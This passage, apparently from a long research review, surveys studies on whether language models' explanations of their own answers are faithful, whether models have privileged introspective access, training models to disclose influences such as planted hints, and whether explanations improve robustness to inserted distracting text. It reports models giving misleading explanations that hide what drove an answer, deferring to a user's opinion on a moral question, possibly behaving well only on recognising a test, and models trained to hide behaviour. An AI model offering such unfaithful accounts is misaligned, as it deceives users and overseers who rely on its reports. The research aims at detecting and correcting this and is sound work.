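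Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The second case in each pair was usually a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models served as observers, and GPT-5.2's explanations raised their average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Every model's explanations helped overall, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. As in Kalyvas and colleagues' study, size mattered mostly among small models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 28.4%, less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained 33.8%.

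These gains depend on the observers as well as the explanations. Without an explanation, the observers tended to expect the model's answer to change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. The two most accurate observers improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A stronger observer can work out more from the cases alone, so the explanation adds less.

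The averages also include failures. The gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain there was −30.4%. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, more than twice the actual 35.6%.

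### Explanations that point the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations and 15.1% of Qwen 3 0.6B's were highly misleading. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they can include cases the observers would have got wrong without any explanation.

In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It gave the reasonable-sounding explanation that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have kept the car on course both times. Both choices instead spared the women. The researchers took only one answer to each case, so the reversal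 could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

On the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The example above therefore doesn't mean that models generally hide the influence of sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant features.

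### When people make the predictions

Language models acting as observers may not use explanations as people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on yes/no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The observers saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation on that question.

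With GPT-4's explanations, the 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is a normalized gain of about 5%, and with roughly 700 predictions in each condition, it could easily be due to chance. The explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations led people away from a correct guess. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

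Language models appeared to benefit far more, with an average improvement of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. However, a language model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Large gains for automated observers are therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help a person.

The kind of explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own explanations with *feature attributions*, which an outside method produces by altering parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy, averaged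 over the three models.

| Explanation shown | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

A sentence copied from the passage by the outside method helped the observer predict the model's answers much more than the model's own explanation after the fact. Rewriting the attribution in more fluent prose removed most of its benefit. The step-by-step reasoning helped the most. Reasoning from the Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of what the observer learned was about the passage and the task rather than the model that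 wrote the reasoning.

For the Qwen 3 models in the 18-model study, the short explanations in the answers were more useful than the step-by-step reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant points may have been harder to find in the reasoning.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

If one model's reasoning also predicts other models' answers, the model may not need information about itself to explain its own answers accurately. For example, it might correctly explain its diagnosis of heart disease using general information about what usually matters in such diagnoses. Researchers say that a model has *privileged access* if it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

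Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For all five families, the model's own explanations were more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Explanations from other families thus provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

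The small remaining advantage was statistically significant, but it may not come from introspection. The researchers varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, the model could base its answer on what it had just written, as in Camburu and colleagues' explanation-first design. Models that reason before answering could also have drawn on their written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models don't reason first and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

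In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found even less sign of self-knowledge when they asked models about their general tendencies. They measured behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied between subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences in behaviour perfectly.

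| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The last three rows use the same test questions. Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. A model's predictions about itself fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' behaviour, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. On tests of harmful behaviour, models working from a description alone predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 predicted their own behaviour no more accurately than much smaller models predicted theirs.

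The two studies are compatible because they test different things. An explanation of one answer could draw on information the model used to produce that answer. A rate such as "how often I give in to objections" summarises many conversations and may not be contained in any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as a possible reason for their results. The same reasoning could apply to decision boundaries, because a model has to predict its answers to inputs it hasn't yet processed in order to place a boundary correctly.

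Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. However, some models can sometimes detect that researchers have added the representation of a concept to their internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Some of the best results come from models that researchers trained to predict or report on themselves.

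### Predicting behaviour and describing a computation

A model might predict its own behaviour better than any outsider could without observing how it works. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves, because a model has the same learned concepts as the system it is modelling, but doesn't take this as proof that models are aware of their own processing.

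Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model must use information about its internal state that isn't available from the input, and it must represent that state as its own. They argue that existing experiments don't establish that models meet both conditions.

In one of these experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model learned to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the sentences alone, without access to the model's later processing, and it did at least as well, so the model may not have been observing its own activity. In another experiment, models had to report whether researchers had tampered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt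 pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported tampering in these cases too, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than tampering in particular.

Their second condition is hard to test from outside. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number passed a threshold. It might be right nearly every time and have privileged access to the number without having any representation of itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that accurate reports are often not enough, and that researchers need evidence about the mechanism that produces them.

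The direct and indirect tests don't provide such evidence, because both compare what the model says with its later answers. A false account can still predict most decisions, as the one based on debt-to-income ratio does in the loan example, so a language model could be wrong about its own reasons and still score well.

Evidence from inside a model doesn't yet solve the practical problem either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help an observer predict the effect of changing the prompt, when tested on behaviour found in a large collection of mostly real conversations. Someone who can query the model can make the change and see what happens. Trying an income of £40,000 would show whether it was enough for the loan, and trying lower incomes would show whether less would do. An explanation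 such as "too much debt" is harder to check, because someone first has to think of a case in which a different reason would have led to a different answer.

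## Training language models to report their reasons

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a language model's answers, but counterfactual experiments can identify some of them. Researchers change one thing in a prompt, see whether the model's answer changes, and train the model to report the result. This differs from training on rationales to make answers more accurate, because it rewards a model for correctly reporting that it followed a bad hint.

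### One training example

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question followed by "Hint: A", and the model answers A. The researchers delete the hint, run the model again and get B. They now have a label, "would change to B". They show the model the original prompt, ask how its answer would change without the hint, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss

−log p(label | prompt and question)

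where p is the probability the model gives to the label. At a probability of 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 90% it is 0.11. If the model had answered A both times, the label would have been "would not change", although the answer agreed with the hint.

The training set needs both examples where a change to the prompt alters the model's answer and examples where it doesn't. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that if only 5% of answers change, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change.

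In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on examples of this kind. They also trained it to predict the effects of changes to its internal activity. For example, they ran it on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed from France to Italy. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether Qwen's answer would change and what the answer would be.

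| Model making the prediction | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did change the answer in about half the cases.

### When the model changes during training

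Li and colleagues took their labels from the original Qwen and kept that model as the one to be explained. Training alters the copy that does the explaining, so a label that is right about the original can be wrong about the copy. For example, a hint that changes the original's answer may no longer change the copy's.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can follow the model's current behaviour anyway. They kept the original labels but added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

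loss = explanation loss + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The KL divergence measures how far the current model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat despite the penalty. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

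Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. On the hint task, a λ of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this. Guo and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how well the labels agreed with the current model. They tested this by making new labels at every training step and corrupting some of them. Explanations tracked current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right, but their accuracy collapsed at 60%.

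That threshold may not apply more widely. Labels taken from Llama agreed with Qwen's own labels only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the hypothesis.

Explanations and behaviour can match because either one changed to fit the other. To test whether explanations could adapt to a new behaviour, Guo and colleagues also trained the model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it explanations for those answers. It later correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance.

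### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model that can correctly say whether a detail would change its answer may still omit that detail when asked for its reasons. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model judges that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgment to Jordan wanting the credit, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

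The researchers used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word or a user's opinion had changed their decision. Separately, they used reinforcement learning to train models' written explanations, giving a reward of 1 if an explanation mentioned an influential insertion or omitted one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

Supervised training raised the correlation between the predicted and actual influence of inserted words from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen, but the models still failed to mention these influences in their explanations. After reinforcement learning, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The results for users' opinions are harder to interpret because the paper gives the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training.

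Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches detection but not disclosure. This may depend on what the models are trained to write. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used supervised training on the disclosure itself. They had a model end each answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or another AI's answer. They then ran the model four times without that information. They rewrote the line to name the source if the model gave the suggested answer at most once, and changed it to "none" if the model gave that answer at least three times.

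On users' suggestions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and uninfluential suggestions, from 0.49 to 0.86 (chance is 0.50). Training on shuffled labels left it at chance, so the gain did not come from learning the format alone. Another version trained the model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer could not have told whether the suggestion had influenced it.

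### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Nearly all these experiments plant a known influence in the prompt. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) compared planted hints with more varied changes. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A second model, the simulator, read this reasoning and predicted the first model's answer to a changed prompt. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

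With planted hints, the simulator's score improved by 35 points. On one set of logic problems, the share of influential hints it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's doughnut was wrong and says they think it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view but justified answering no by saying the offence was minor. After training, it still deferred to the user, but its reasoning showed the deference. It reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

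For the ordinary questions, a language model wrote variations on the originals, such as replacing "most" with "least". Here the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, even this gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. (The main score for hints combines detection and false-alarm rates, so the 35 and the 2 are not on quite the same scale.)

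A model can pass most hint tests by learning the single habit of comparing the hint with the answer it would otherwise have given. But in variations on ordinary questions, the feature that matters can be different each time. Training on either kind of change did not transfer to the other, and it raised the score only from 53% to 57% on hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect.

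### CHIVE: finding unplanned influences

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find influences that nobody had planted. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
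4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

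Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them.

They used the claims to evaluate three tools that put a model's internal activity into readable form. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about the activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in prose, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it into labelled features. An observer read Gemma's transcript, with or without a tool, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The table shows the chance that the observer rated a random true claim above a random false one,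 where guessing would give 0.5.

| Observer | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. Their outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The connection appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the true claims. In one case, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

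All three tools have helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual behaviour. Such training often leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, so the observer can read it without a tool.

### How far the training carried over

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data, teaching each model to answer yes or no when shown its own transcript and a claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 from its own investigations. Neither training set targeted planted hints, but the researchers tested both models on them. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported error rates, and Claude Opus 4.8 is included as an outside comparison.

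| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue to an exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue to an exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

This transfer is broader than Hase and Potts found because it goes from varied behaviour to planted hints. The larger model's gains look small partly because it rarely answered yes even after training. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on simulated safety tests, and came close to Claude Opus's performance.

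Zhou and colleagues also found that varied training helped. Training on four kinds of information transferred partly to new kinds, while training only on users' suggestions made reports about the other kinds worse.

Yes-or-no answers are useful only if someone already has a possible cause in mind. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write out causes instead, the larger model improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answers to planted hints, but the smaller one did not improve. On new investigations, the written explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

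### Privileged access or learned regularities

A trained model might report its reasons accurately because it has privileged access to its own processing. Or it might have learned patterns that any observer could learn from the same examples, such as its tendency to agree with users on moral questions.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test, which trains two models on the same facts about one of them and compares how well each predicts that model's behaviour. The models had to predict simple properties of an answer, such as its second character. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, against 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o had a similar advantage in predicting itself, at 49.4% against Llama's 36.6%.

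Li and colleagues' results for Qwen and Llama show the same pattern, but other results don't. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama (76.5% to 74.5%). Karvonen and colleagues trained the same Qwen and Llama models as Li and colleagues, using 23,944 CHIVE claims about each, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of open models, and concluded from cross-model tests that the gains need not come from privileged access.

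The length of the answers may explain part of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could simulate itself by working out its answer internally and then reporting a property of that answer. This is feasible for one letter or word, as in Li and colleagues' hint task, but much harder for a long response. Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict the length of their own responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. CHIVE mostly studies long responses. Karvonen and colleagues offer other possible explanations, including that a model needs more data to show an advantage on such varied behaviour.

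When a model does predict itself best, the reason may be similarity. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues argue that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. Some of Li and colleagues' own results fit this. They trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 63.9, or 74.1 once the researchers had aligned its internal representations with the smaller model's.

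Learned regularities are less able to explain results from experiments that change a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict itself. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without training it to predict its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues found a much larger effect with their nonsense questions. They also found that altering the trained model's internal activity changed its answers and its explanations together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanations reused some of the computation behind the answers, although each of their models was trained on a single narrow task.

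*Self-Interpretability* (2025) gave models new preferences by training them on choices, such as between two flats, and then asked them how much weight they put on each feature. The researchers asked the original models the same questions to check that the answers couldn't be guessed from common sense. Singh and colleagues report that further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation between stated and actual weights to about 0.75 in new areas. It also improved reports of preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. But another model trained on the same choices might also have been able to infer the new weights, so this is weaker evidence of privileged access than a test with a second model would be.

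Training can also make a model easier to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning made models better at predicting their own behaviour on one test. But predictions based on other models' average behaviour also improved, because the tuned models had become more typical. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtract the second improvement before crediting a model with self-knowledge.

On this evidence, models can learn to use information about their own processing on narrow tasks with short answers, but learned regularities alone can explain the results on varied behaviour. This distinction matters most when no clean experiment is possible, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. If the model had learned only regularities, its explanation could reflect only what it had learned from its training examples.

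## Whether explaining makes a model more robust

A language model can learn to report an influence without learning to resist it, as in Hase and Potts' doughnut example. Explaining might still make a model more *robust*, meaning it stays accurate when someone attacks its inputs, when new data differ from the training data, or when a misleading cue disappears.

Many failures of robustness come from *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not for the right reason. For example, a classifier of film reviews may learn that "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews, and then label an enthusiastic review of a horror film as negative.

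Explanations could make a model more robust in four ways. One part of the model could hide irrelevant text from the part that makes the prediction. Developers could train the model on pairs of examples that differ only in the details that change the correct answer. They could also train it to give people's reasons along with its answers. Or the model could write out its reasoning before it answers. Most experiments on these methods date from 2019 to 2022 and used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so their exact numbers are a poor guide to the language models of 2026.

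### Hiding distracting text

In models with a separate selector and predictor, the selector could drop a misleading sentence before the predictor sees it. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) by adding a sentence at the start or end of texts from five datasets. In a positive review of a beer's appearance, they inserted "The tea looks horrible." In a passage that supports the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they inserted "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The correct answer stayed the same each time.

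Random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points, but sentences tailored to the text lowered them much more. The table shows scores before and after the tailored attacks for a model that uses the whole input, a model with a selector, and a model whose selector was also trained on evidence that people had marked.

| Task | Full input | With selector | Selector trained on human rationales |
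|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

On four of the five tasks, the attack lowered the score less when the model had a selector. The difference was largest for beer reviews, where the full-input model's accuracy fell below the 68.9% it would have reached by always giving the more common label. On SQuAD, the model with a selector lost fewer points but still scored lower under attack, because hiding text had already lowered its score by ten points. On MultiRC, the two models scored within a point of each other under attack. The selector therefore clearly improved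 the score under attack only for fact-checking and beer reviews, and a second selector design, SPECTRA, did so only for beer reviews.

The hotel reviews show how hiding text can backfire. The task was to judge the hotel's cleanliness, and the inserted sentences included the irrelevant "My car is dirty." The selector kept the word "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, but "old" or "new" only half the time. In the beer reviews, it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" 20.5% of the time when they described tea. The selector apparently kept words that usually matter, regardless of what they described. A misleading word may also do more harm in a short selection than in a full review, because the predictor receives less other evidence.

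The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, a sentence inserted at the end lowered the selector model's score from 77.1 to 72.1, while one inserted at the beginning lowered it to 40.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where in a passage the evidence usually appears.

### Why human rationales didn't help

One might expect a selector to resist distractions better if people have shown it what good evidence looks like. Instead, the falls grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. To find out why, Chen and colleagues measured an *attack capture rate*:

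capture rate = inserted text that the selector keeps / all inserted text

A selector that ignored every attack would have a rate of 0. On MultiRC, the rate was 35.8% for the ordinary selector and 58.7% for the one trained on human rationales.

On FEVER, with the attack at the beginning of the passage, training on human rationales had two opposing effects. The selector kept the real evidence in 88% of cases instead of 66%, but it also kept the inserted sentence in 89% of cases instead of 56%. Models were right 91% to 92% of the time when the selector kept only the evidence, 83% to 86% when it kept both, and about 74% when it kept only the inserted sentence. The two effects roughly cancelled out. After the attacks, the models trained on human rationales scored about the same as the others on all three tasks. Their scores fell further, mostly because they started higher.

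The capture rate was probably higher because people mark sentences that resemble the question, and the tailored attacks resemble it too. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on human rationales made it easier for an attacker to change which words the selector kept.

A simple remedy worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, this cut the fall from 5.2 to 0.6 points for the ordinary selector and from 8.8 to 3.9 for the one trained on human rationales. The selectors learned to drop tailored attacks too, even though the random sentences were unrelated to the texts. The same training did much less for a full-input model that had also learned to mark the evidence, cutting its fall only from 14.8 to 13.1 points. That model could learn which sentences to ignore, but it still used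 the full text to make its prediction.

This route can protect a model only from added text, which is why Chen and colleagues chose attacks that add text. If an attacker alters the evidence itself, the selector has to keep the altered sentence and the predictor has to process it correctly.

### Training on edited pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to remove spurious correlations from the training data. They paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without any unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from three stars to eight. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

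Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews containing the word "horror" are negative. The workers rewrite each review to reverse its verdict but keep the word "horror", which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The combined data contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word, so it no longer predicts the verdict. In the real data, a simple linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Adding the rewritten reviews removed both associations.

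That classifier labeled 80% of the original reviews correctly but only 51% of the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. The table compares the accuracy of two neural networks when trained on 3,400 original reviews and when trained on 1,700 originals plus their rewritten versions. The Bi-LSTM learned only from these reviews, while BERT had already learned from a large body of text.

| Test data | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, pairs | BERT, originals | BERT, pairs |
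|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gains on rewritten reviews are the least informative, because the training and test rewrites came from the same project and may share a style. BERT distinguished rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time. The last three rows are better evidence, since nobody had rewritten those texts. BERT gained much less than the Bi-LSTM, probably because its earlier training had already reduced its reliance on many of the spurious patterns.

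### Why the pairs failed elsewhere

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from the *language inference* dataset that Camburu and colleagues used, in which each pair is labelled implication, contradiction or neither. With these edits in the training data, BERT's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten, and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary pairs. But according to Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Huang and colleagues found in 2020 that the edits did not help models generalise to other language inference data.

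According to Joshi and He, the arithmetic that neutralises "horror" also neutralises good evidence that the workers leave unchanged. In one example, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This implies the second sentence, "the two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn the second sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, so it no longer helps the model tell them apart. As a result, the model may fail to classify "the three children near the lady are eating something" as a contradiction. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if the edits change only a small part of the genuine evidence, the model can do worse on new data than it would without the edits.

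They then sorted the workers' edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing words or adding a negation, and trained the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. After training on insertions, the model got 79.3% of other insertions right, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. It got only 55.0% of negations right, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary model.

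Joshi and He found that accuracy on a different dataset rose when they included more types of edit but kept the number of examples the same. Edited pairs were better than the same number of ordinary examples only up to about 2,000 examples, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of edit. With all the edited pairs, BERT scored 60.2% on the other dataset, against 59.7% with ordinary examples. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the pairs and 73.8% with ordinary examples.

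The edits also strengthened a spurious correlation in the original data, where sentences with "no" or "not" are usually contradictions. Workers who needed a contradiction often added one of these words. On examples where the negation does not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

The two tasks may differ because one requires workers to change more of the text. A coherent rewrite of a film review has to alter most of the evidence, since the verdict usually appears in several places, whereas changing one word is often enough to reverse the relation between two short sentences. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied edits to reviews, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than people's minimal edits did. Minimal edits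 make a counterfactual explanation easier to use, but in training data they can leave too much of the evidence unchanged.

### Training on a model's own counterfactuals

The crowd workers' edits change the correct label, while the counterfactual explanations discussed earlier change the model's output, which may be wrong. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations during training, so that a model learns from the flaws in its own explanations.

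In each round of training, a program takes a sample of cases and searches for counterfactuals under the current model. The model then adjusts its weights to reduce

classification loss + λ₁·[M(x′) − M(x⁺)] + λ₂·attack loss + λ₃·penalty

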